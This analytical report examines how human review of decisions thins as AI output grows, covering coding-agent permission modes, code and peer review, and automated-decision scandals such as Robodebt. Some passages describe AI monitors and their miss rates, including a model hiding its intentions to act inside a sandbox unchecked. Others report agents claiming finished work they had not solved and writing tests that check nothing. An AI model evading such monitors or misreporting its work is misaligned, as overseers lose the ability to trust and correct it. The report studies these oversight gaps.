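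Anthropic made the change deliberately, but users did not necessarily choose it. Users who had already chosen another default kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch. Those who had never changed the setting saw a notice and stopped reviewing individual actions unless they switched back.

How much review was lost depends on what each user did before. Users who read every prompt lost a real safeguard and got a different one, while those who clicked "yes" without reading lost very little. Users with a broad rule allowing Python commands may have gained protection, because auto mode sets such rules aside and examines the commands. Anyone who switches from bypass mode to auto mode also gains a check on their agents' actions.

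Auto mode may also reduce a more useful kind of human involvement. In February, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic called these stops an important kind of oversight, but Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stopped to ask. According to its documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This takes away some decisions that users seem to think about, as well as those they approve with little scrutiny.

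Some customers make exceptions when the stakes are high. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at the health company Garner set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting the feature, so their examples don't show how common such exceptions are.

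### Harm in manual and automatic sessions

Anthropic's main evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026, before the default changed. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

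These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show which mode has the lower overall rate of serious harm. Suppose the safety system flags 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto sessions. About six manual sessions and seven auto sessions per 100,000 would then contain serious harm, giving manual approval a slightly lower rate. Manual approval has the lower rate whenever auto sessions are more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Auto sessions might be flagged that often if the safety system reacts to dangerous attempts that auto mode then blocks. Anthropic's article doesn't include the flagging rate for each kind of session.

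People also chose which mode to use. If others do what the engineer at Gusto does, the most dangerous work goes into manual sessions, and these will contain more serious harm even if human review works well. Some manual sessions may also have had little human review, because many users had broad allow rules by then and a harmful command could run without anyone seeing an approval prompt.

However, comparing per session probably makes auto mode look worse than comparing per action would, because auto mode sessions tend to run longer and so give the agent more chances to do damage.

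Auto mode is probably at least as safe as the way most people used prompts, judging by these figures and the experiment on testers, but this evidence doesn't show that it is safer than careful review. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, auto mode missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported an independent test with a much higher miss rate on ambiguous tasks, where users hadn't specified what the agent was allowed to act on.

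A fairer comparison would assign the starting mode at random and count serious harm across all sessions, not only flagged ones. It would also need to cover more than programming, because programmers can run tests and undo most changes, but people can't undo an agent's wrong email to a client. Anthropic's August figures are all from Claude Code, yet the October change applies to apps that people use for other work.

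### OpenAI's internal figures

OpenAI has published a smaller set of comparable numbers on its own staff's use of Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The old default mode would have interrupted a user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

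Human review of individual actions therefore fell from 720 cases to three. Trębacz and colleagues put the overall reduction at about 200-fold. Auto-review refused 90% of the dangerous actions in invented examples of an agent overstepping. Auto mode's rate in Anthropic's experiment was similar, at 89%, but the test cases were different, so this is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

Nobody checked the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox before they ran, whichever mode was on. OpenAI relies on the sandbox, rather than additional review, to limit the damage these actions can do. This works well for an accidental deletion that the user can undo, but less well against a model that hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues say such a model could act inside the sandbox without triggering Auto-review.

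### Review that the logs don't record

Usage logs leave out review that happens in other programs, so people may still have reviewed the work from a session with no approval prompts. A developer might let an agent edit twenty files without a single approval prompt, then read every change before sharing it with colleagues, who often review the finished code too. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 74% said they manually reviewed the changes that agents made.

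The logs also omit some of the work that people are least likely to watch. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions excludes non-interactive use, where a script or schedule starts the agent and nobody may be watching. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity and has not yet developed a way to measure it. In its API data, Anthropic can't reliably link separate calls into one job, so it can't tell whether a person who approved the first step saw the later ones.

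Reading the finished code can't fully replace reviewing an agent's actions before approving them, because some actions leave no trace in the code. An agent can copy a password to an outside server or delete a backup and still deliver a correct bug fix. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, about the same share as other developers. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did, which means few had a routine way to discover actions that didn't show up in the code.

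## Code review and peer review when output grows faster than reviewers

Many software teams require a colleague to approve each change before it enters their shared code, a practice known as code review. Academic conferences and journals likewise ask experts to judge papers before accepting them. Both practices began when writing a change or a paper took far longer than reviewing one, but language models have sped up the writing more than the reviewing.

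### How much code there is to review

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. Both figures come from the company's IPO filing, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). Claude's share of merged code rose from single digits when Claude Code came out in February 2025 to over 80% by May 2026, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026).

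Nobody can review that much code the way they did in 2024. Suppose an engineer then spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes. At the same pace, reading 45 times as much would take 45 hours a day. The volume probably exaggerates the work, since agents write many tests and repetitive passages that a reviewer can skim. But even an engineer who reviewed code for eight hours a day would have to read nearly six times as fast to cover everything.

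Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes the tool. The best figures for developers in general come from a study of more than 100,000 GitHub users by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, summarized in *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive tools and 180% with autonomous agents. With agents, however, the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, so the average release contained about 2.2 times as many commits as before.

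The study attributes the gap to the human and organizational steps between writing code and releasing it. If that's right, the gap is evidence that review still holds code back, because releases would have grown much faster if people had approved everything unread. But the gap may also exist partly because agents save their work in smaller steps, or because people use them for experiments they never intend to release. Many GitHub projects also have only one developer and no code review.

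Review takes the author's time as well as the reviewer's. Authors at Google spent an average of about 60 minutes of active work on each change between requesting review and final submission, according to a figure from before 2025. At that rate, an engineer whose agents produce ten changes a day would spend ten hours a day on this. Google has built a system that saves some of that time by proposing edits in response to reviewers' comments, but the author may then never look closely at the change.

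### Approval without examination

None of these figures measures how much of the code a person read, and a record of approval shows only that someone accepted the change.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a typical case where an agent's tests pass and a reviewer looks over a short list of changed lines. The record may not show whether the tests covered the behavior that matters, or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. Jarmak also distinguishes reviews that can stop a change from advisory reviews, where the system can record a rejection and still run the code.

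Reviewers can't safely rely on an agent's report that it has finished. Jarmak reports 1,750 runs on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work in every one of its runs but solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an external check.

Google's 2025 DORA study of nearly 5,000 technology professionals is the closest thing to a broad measure of defects that escape review. According to Bhati, it found that organizations with higher AI adoption delivered software faster but less stably. The study is observational, so AI may not have caused the instability. Even if it did, the reason could be thinner review or worse code. In an early version of the SWE-chat data, agents' code had more security vulnerabilities than code written by people, which points to worse code.

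A company could separate the two by having independent experts thoroughly examine a sample of merged changes and comparing their findings with the original reviewers'. A small random sample would give an imprecise detection rate. If 2% of changes are defective, a random hundred contain about two defective ones, and one miss moves the measured rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak illustrates testing AI graders on equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items and then reweighting the results, which would also work for human reviewers.

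### Conference submissions and reviewers

Conferences publish better records of their reviewers than software companies do. The table shows figures that Gan and Gan collected for ICLR and NeurIPS, two of the main machine learning conferences. Reviewers write individual assessments, and area chairs weigh them and help decide which papers to accept.

| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs | Submissions per area chair |
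|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 7,262 | 8,950 | 624 | 11.6 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 823 | 14.1 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 13,640 | 1,393 | 11.2 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1,663 | 13.0 |

Submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference, rose by 59.8% in a year, while the number of area chairs rose by 31.9%. The number of reviewers more than doubled that year, when a new rule required authors to review for the conference. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, tripled its program committee to 28,000 people for 2026 while submissions doubled to nearly 29,000.

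The number of reviewers grew faster than the number of papers, but experienced people were harder to find. Graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, and ICLR warns that people at the very beginning of their careers may not recognize common mistakes in experimental design. The number of area chairs, whose work a newcomer can't easily take over, did not keep up with the number of papers.

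ICLR received about 20,000 submissions for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. If the number of area chairs kept growing by 31.9% a year, ICLR would have about 1,430 for 2027, with 42 papers each.

AI isn't the only cause of the growth in machine learning research. ICLR says much of that growth came before AI tools could contribute much. It's also unclear how much of the recent surge is due to cheaper models and how much to better ones.

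### Limits on submissions

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. Its 99-member program committee feared a flood of papers whose authors couldn't explain them, because AI tools had made it much easier to solve open problems without understanding the area. The committee debated and voted through new rules for 2027, which STOC calls experiments:

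- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and the conference posts every submission publicly. This is partly to discourage unfinished drafts, and partly so that reviewers can show papers to language models without breaching confidentiality.
- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. AI may help with the slides, but the author has to appear on screen and present. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.
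- Authors and reviewers may use language models and are expected to disclose how they did so.

The committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without limits. By early November, before the videos were due, STOC listed 1,665. That is about 17 papers per committee member, whereas 800 submissions would have meant 8. Submissions doubled despite the limits, though the limits may have kept the number from rising further.

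The video requirement is the cleverest of the rules because making a video takes authors hours that a model can't save them, while reviewers don't have to watch it. The requirement pushes authors to examine the paper themselves before asking anyone else to. If the committee divided up the videos and watched each one once, each member would spend about seven hours watching.

However, an author can give an excellent talk about a proof that contains a subtle error. The instructions also let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, which seems to conflict with the committee's assurance that it is still evaluating mainly the paper. An overloaded reviewer could use this rule to quickly reject a good paper because the speaker was nervous.

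ICLR's limits for 2027 are looser. An author may appear on up to 20 submissions, and only one of these may lack an author qualified to review for the conference. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 submissions the year before, so the 20-paper limit affects almost nobody. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those had authors with several such papers, so the one-paper limit could have removed at most 8% of submissions. It will remove more if such papers have multiplied, as ICLR expects, but not nearly enough to offset a threefold rise.

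ICLR had some reason to target these papers. In 2026 it rejected a quarter of them without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with program committee members as authors. ICLR also says many were excellent, so a blanket limit will exclude some good work. The rule gives newcomers a reason to add a qualified researcher who contributed nothing as a coauthor, and ICLR is watching for this.

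### Thinner review and ranking by risk

If a conference doesn't reduce its intake or find more experts, each paper gets less attention. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026) model the consequences in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*. In their model, reviewers properly verify a share q of papers, equal to their capacity divided by the total work of verifying everything, up to a maximum of 1. They judge the rest by impressions, such as benchmark scores or how technical a paper looks. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

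1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)² × r),

where r is the variance of the errors in those impressions divided by the variance of the papers' true value.

Suppose reviewers could just verify everything, and submissions then rose fivefold with no new capacity. q would fall to 20%. If r is 1, the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.78, so scores would still be fairly informative. (The formula treats every score as a blend of verification and impression. If a paper gets either one or the other, as You and colleagues describe it, (1 − q) shouldn't be squared and the correlation is 0.75.)

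In the model, authors divide their effort between making a claim true and making it look good, and the reward for looking good increases as verification becomes rarer. Below some level of verification, authors do best by putting no effort into truth. This can happen while a conference's scores still track quality reasonably well, so the conference's reputation is a poor warning sign.

You et al. call this collapse a mathematical inevitability if capacity stays fixed while claims grow exponentially. That condition is too pessimistic, since AAAI has tripled its committee and STOC and ICLR have limited submissions. The model also leaves out authors who care about being right for its own sake, and assumes reviewers choose what to verify at random. Reviewers who can tell which papers are likely to be wrong would do better with the same hours.

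Bhati recommends this kind of ranking for code. A high-risk change might need automated security analysis, tests written by people, review by whoever owns that code and a trial release to a few users, while a documentation fix needs far less. Teams can often estimate a change's stakes from the files it touches. A change to the payment system deserves a closer look than one to a help page, whoever wrote it. Papers are harder to rank this way because an error in a proof doesn't show until someone reads the proof. Conferences therefore tend to rank papers by signs such as who wrote them, which is unfair to unknown authors with good results.

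As with flagged card orders, ranking is only as good as the signs of risk, and authors who know the criteria can avoid attention.

### AI reviewers

AAAI added a clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers it sent for full review in 2026. Others want to go further. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged the experts' reviews unusually good.

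Two other comparisons they cite had conflicting results. For 119 articles in the journal BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Such ratings show how useful a review seems, which matters to authors who want advice. They are weaker evidence of whether it catches errors, because a thoughtful, well-organized review can miss a mistake that invalidates the paper's conclusions.

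Human reviewers miss mistakes too. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, found more than 50 hallucinated claims in ICLR 2026 submissions that several human reviewers had overlooked.

Voss mainly discusses a University of Auckland study in which the most consistent AI reviewer gave the same score ten times in a row for only 56.5% of papers. That sounds worse than it is, because a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would produce ten identical scores for only about 54% of papers. Human reviewers often disagree too. Consistent scores also aren't necessarily accurate, since a model could give the same wrong score every time.

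Many reviewers already use AI, with or without permission. ICML, a machine learning conference with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026, randomly assigned some reviewers either to a rule that banned language models or to one that allowed limited help from them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the choice of rule had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the rule that allowed help.

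In an anonymous survey afterward, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help admitted to at least one forbidden use. Because many reviewers broke the rules, the difference between reviewing with and without AI may be larger than the experiment found. The violations also show that a reviewer's name on a report doesn't prove they did the reviewing themselves. Only 1,486 people answered the survey, so these shares may not hold for all reviewers.

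AI code reviewers can share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code, so it helps to use checks that work differently. GitHub scans agents' changes for known vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and exposed passwords before the changes are ready for review. It says such scans have stopped hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities.

Tests are another option, but having an agent write more of them doesn't by itself make its code safer. In a 2026 study that Bhati describes, agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Many of the tests only displayed what the code did, without checking whether it was right. Asking for more tests made no significant difference to the results.

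Meta's test-generation system discarded most of its tests before engineers reviewed the rest. In a trial on Instagram's code, 75% of the generated tests built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that earlier tests had missed. The system recommended only tests that had passed filters like these, and engineers accepted 73% of its recommendations. Cheap inference makes it affordable to discard three tests for every one that engineers review.

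You et al. want AI in peer review to work similarly, by running a paper's code or checking its claims against the evidence rather than imitating reviewers' scores. A system trained to predict human scores can process any number of papers without verifying anything in them. Authors can also learn to satisfy an automated check. At NeurIPS 2024, an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but they could fool it with made-up justifications.

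### Checks that people could never afford

Cheap inference also makes it affordable to run checks that nobody would otherwise have made. Few authors can get an expert to go through every step of a draft before they submit it. Google's Paper Assistant Tool checks computer science papers in this way, and only the authors see its comments.

*Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that at ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool found significant gaps in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said it prompted them to run new experiments. These are self-reports, and people who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond. Still, many authors evidently submit work with gaps that a model can find. Because authors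 use the tool before submission, it reduces the number of errors that reach reviewers without taking a decision away from them. However, reviewers may then miss a larger share of the remaining errors because errors are rarer.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. Unlike a test, which tries particular inputs, such a proof covers every input within stated limits. These proofs used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. At the refund reviewer's $36 an hour, that would be about $1.4 million, and experts in formal proof cost more. The libraries may be simpler than seL4 and the properties narrower, so the two efforts aren't directly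 comparable, but hardly anyone would have paid people to do this for 123 libraries.

A proof also avoids many of the problems with one model reviewing another. A separate program checks every step against fixed logical rules, so a persuasive but invalid argument fails no matter how confident Claude is in it. A person doesn't have to read the whole proof to rely on it.

People still need to read what the proof claims. The proofs for one RISC-V library show that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or code that runs without crashing but gives the wrong answer. Reviewing these claims is far quicker than reviewing all the code, but the reviewer needs to know how people will use the library. If the claims leave out the danger that matters, even a correct proof will make users overconfident.

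The method works best for properties that someone can state exactly, such as never reading outside the memory a program has reserved. It is much less useful for deciding whether a refund bot treats customers fairly. It can also create work for reviewers. Claude had to patch bugs in some of the libraries before it could prove them secure, and a maintainer who wants those patches has to decide how closely to read them.

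## Cases where high-stakes decisions lost their human review

The four cases below concern welfare debts, accusations of fraud, medical bills and contracts for veterans' hospitals. The first three used ordinary software that applied fixed rules, not a language model. They therefore show what organizations do when one more decision costs almost nothing, but they can't show the effect of falling inference prices. All four became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often important decisions lose their review.

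### Robodebt

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch could lead a compliance officer to check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, get detailed pay records from the employer, but it didn't create a debt by itself. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, picking those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

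In 2015 the Australian government approved a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the department's previous pace, that would have taken 43 years. Under the scheme, the department told recipients to explain online why the income they had reported differed from their employer's figure. If they didn't reply, or if they confirmed the employer's figure, software spread that income evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be a whole year. The software then raised a debt for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid.

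Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when they earned nothing. Averaging gives them an income of $1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 when they earned nothing. The law based benefits on actual earnings in each fortnight, so this person could have claimed correctly and still received a bill, possibly with a 10% penalty.

Often only the recipient could catch the mistake, and they might have to document earnings from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Its staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department had reason to expect that most debts would go through unchecked. The Commission found that the predicted savings depended on reducing staff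 involvement, and preferably eliminating it.

Yet officers had never reviewed most of these files. They had examined about 60,000 from the three years, or 7% of the new total, and had probably already found most of the money. The rest weren't worth pursuing until software could do the work, much as cheap inference makes it worth sorting an email. But these decisions could cost a person thousands of dollars, which shows that a decision can have high stakes when it is first delegated.

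Robodebt has no meaningful error rate because its method was faulty. Some recipients may have been overpaid, but averaging alone couldn't prove it. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about $2,000 each, The New Daily (2023) reported. Information Age reported that 526,000 people received debt notices, but that figure may include notices that didn't rest on averaging. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

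Hundreds of thousands of recipients could see these errors at once, unlike people whose mail a spam filter hides, but their complaints corrected at most their own debts. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way the department assessed income wouldn't change. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), and tribunals rejected averaging in numerous individual cases. The department kept using it until November 2019.

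### MiDAS

Until October 2013, staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency decided whether claimants had committed fraud. A computer system called MiDAS then took over much of that work. Bridge Michigan describes the system as designed to operate without human oversight.

Claimants who sued over MiDAS in federal court described a process much like Robodebt, and an appeals court summarized their allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). They alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who lost a job partway through seemed to have earned wages while on benefits. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and could find fraud if no answer came within ten days. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits.

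The state eventually re-examined roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported. The computer alone had decided more than 20,000 of them. A review published in December 2016 found that 93% of the computer's determinations were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). If that rate held for all of them, the state had falsely accused people in at least 18,600 cases. (It is the error rate among findings of fraud, not among all the claims that MiDAS processed.)

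An audit of just ten randomly chosen fraud findings would have exposed the problem, since about nine of them would have been false. If each took an hour to check, at $36 an hour, the audit would have cost $360. The cost of review therefore can't explain why fully automated findings continued for 22 months.

In the other cases, about 28,000, the computer flagged the claimant and staff had some involvement, which could range from an investigation to a click. The agency decided that those cases also needed another review.

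FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, spent a year reporting on innocent people who had been fined tens of thousands of dollars. A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to explain better to people why it had accused them. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, said the automated findings violated federal law and demanded a review of all of them (Michigan Public, 2016). The agency had stopped issuing automated findings in August 2015, and it settled a class action for $20 million in 2022. Bridge Michigan writes that MiDAS wrongly flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, but that figure seems to count everyone whose case the state reviewed, and some of the accusations were presumably correct.

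### Cigna's bulk denials

At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, doctors signed denials of payment without opening the patient's file. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported this in 2023, using internal records and interviews with former employees.

Before an insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds, many states require one of its doctors to review the claim. A nurse typically screened the claim first, and the process could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. More than a decade before ProPublica's 2023 investigation, Cigna introduced a system called PXDX, which compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. When a claim didn't match, a doctor rejected it in a batch with others. One former Cigna doctor said that rejecting 50 claims took ten seconds.

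Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way after only nominal review. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Even one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours.

But Cigna had not previously reviewed many of these claims at all. In 2014, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file. It estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would lead it to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Replacing automatic approval with automatic denial moved the cost of mistakes from Cigna and the employers whose plans it runs to the patients.

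The share of PXDX denials that were wrong is unknown. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would reveal few of the errors. A letter from Congress cited a group of Cigna denials, about 80% of which are overturned, but ProPublica reported that those denials concerned requests for approval before treatment. PXDX handles bills for care that patients have already had.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor read his file and upheld the denial because he had no previous record of a deficiency, although such a record would normally require a test. A reviewer independent of Cigna overturned the decision seven months after the test.

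Cigna called the investigation biased and incomplete. It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system never denies care because patients have already been treated. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX claims. He defended the system as a way to avoid paying for unneeded care without hiring many more doctors.

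### Veterans' contracts

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs about 170 hospitals and buys many services from private companies. In February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to review all their contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a program that used OpenAI models to pick out VA contracts to cancel, which he labeled "munchable". ProPublica (2025) reported that he had no experience in government or health care and finished the first version on his second day.

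The program made obvious mistakes. It gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care but never explained how a hospital works. The model flagged one contract even though it could extract no information about it. ProPublica found in a separate analysis of the code that this contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients.

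This is the only one of the four cases in which inference prices could have mattered, and they probably didn't matter much, because the model was already cheap enough for the job in 2023. The VA says it has 76,000 contracts. Sending the first 2,500 words of each to a model twice, as the program did, takes about 500 million tokens, which would have cost about $15,000 at GPT-4's launch price and about $100 at GPT-5.6 Luna's price in July 2026. Having people read each excerpt for ten minutes would have cost about $456,000 at $36 an hour.

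The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and by June 2025 ProPublica had identified at least two dozen of them that the VA had canceled, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research. Lavingia said the VA didn't terminate any contract without human review and that its staff corrected the program's errors. The VA said experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the VA's secrecy made it impossible to have any confidence in this.

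Political deadlines, rather than the volume of machine output, were already rushing the VA's human reviews before Lavingia arrived on March 17. On February 21, officials received a list of 1,049 contract actions to review, clear with senior managers and report on in under 11 hours, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a commentary on the inspector general's findings. One person would have had 38 seconds for each action, and twenty people splitting the list would have had about 13 minutes. Some offices missed the deadline and were told to go ahead with the terminations. An email from the same period limited justifications for keeping a contract to 255 characters. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), published in early March, also predates the program.

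In September 2026 the inspector general reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions it examined. The others had been reinstated or never terminated in this way (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The terminated contracts were worth $1.1 billion, compared with the $120.9 billion the VA first reported (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). The reviews were hasty but generally followed the rules for ending a contract (Heckman, 2026, *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*).

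If the 435 include every termination, at least three-quarters of the contracts that Lavingia's program flagged were kept. That suggests people often overruled it, though perhaps for political reasons or because they ignored the list. Nobody has published the share of its flags that were wrong, or shown how closely staff examined the contracts they canceled, so this case is weak evidence that a language model replaced human judgment.

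### Stakes for whom

A decision-maker who applies the break-even condition may count only its own losses, but in these cases most of the harm fell on others. The table shows how differently each mistake affected the two sides.

| Case | Cost to the affected person | Immediate effect on the decider |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About A$2,000 on average among those who paid, plus distress | Money collected and progress toward a savings target |
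| MiDAS | Repayment and penalties, sometimes tens of thousands of dollars | Repayments and penalties collected |
| Cigna | A bill of up to a few hundred dollars | A claim that the plan didn't have to pay |
| Veterans' contracts | Lost support for patients, staff or research | Savings for leaders to announce, but lost services for hospitals |

Cigna's case shows why cheaper review wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose a plan wrongly denies $350 claims, 5% of patients appeal, and all of them win. The plan saves an average of $332.50 per wrong denial, minus the cost of handling appeals. It would lose that saving if a reviewer corrected the mistake, so on these terms it has no financial reason to review denials, even if review were free. Merchants do have a financial reason to catch card fraud, because they usually bear the chargeback when they accept a fraudulent order.

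The governments behind Robodebt and MiDAS both paid for their mistakes, but only years later and with taxpayers' money. Australia's 2020 settlement over Robodebt was worth $1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and canceled debts.

The veterans' contracts fit this pattern less well because no single party made the decision. Department leaders wanted savings, but the staff asked to justify each contract would have had to work without it if it were cancelled. Leaders dropped some cancellations after a list of more than 870 contracts leaked and drew criticism, according to a letter from two senators on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025). The leaders announced 585 cancellations instead. Publicity helped save some of the contracts, and objections from people who stood to lose something may have helped too.

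In both the Australian and Cigna cases, human review of adverse decisions disappeared when software could make them at almost no cost. Incentives alone don't explain the timing. The Australian government also stood to gain from wrongful debts before 2015, yet its officers contacted recipients and employers. Cigna paid small claims unreviewed for years, even though wrong payments cost it money. Important decisions seem most likely to go unreviewed when errors cost the decider little and a machine can make the decision cheaply. Cheaper inference means machines can also cheaply make decisions that require reading, such as judging a doctor's letter, which fixed rules handled badly.

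### What European law requires

Lawmakers can require human review where the organization making the decision has no reason of its own to pay for it. None of the four cases fell under European law, but they are useful for testing what its rules would cover.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

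Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and European data protection authorities have said that adding a token human step doesn't avoid it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Signing 50 denials in ten seconds would almost certainly not count. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score, even when a clerk at the lender acts on it.

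The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice faults, and override or stop them. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision, and neither sets a minimum detection rate. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a name, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

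The Act, as adopted in 2024, would have applied most of these duties from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under that timetable, neither article applies yet.

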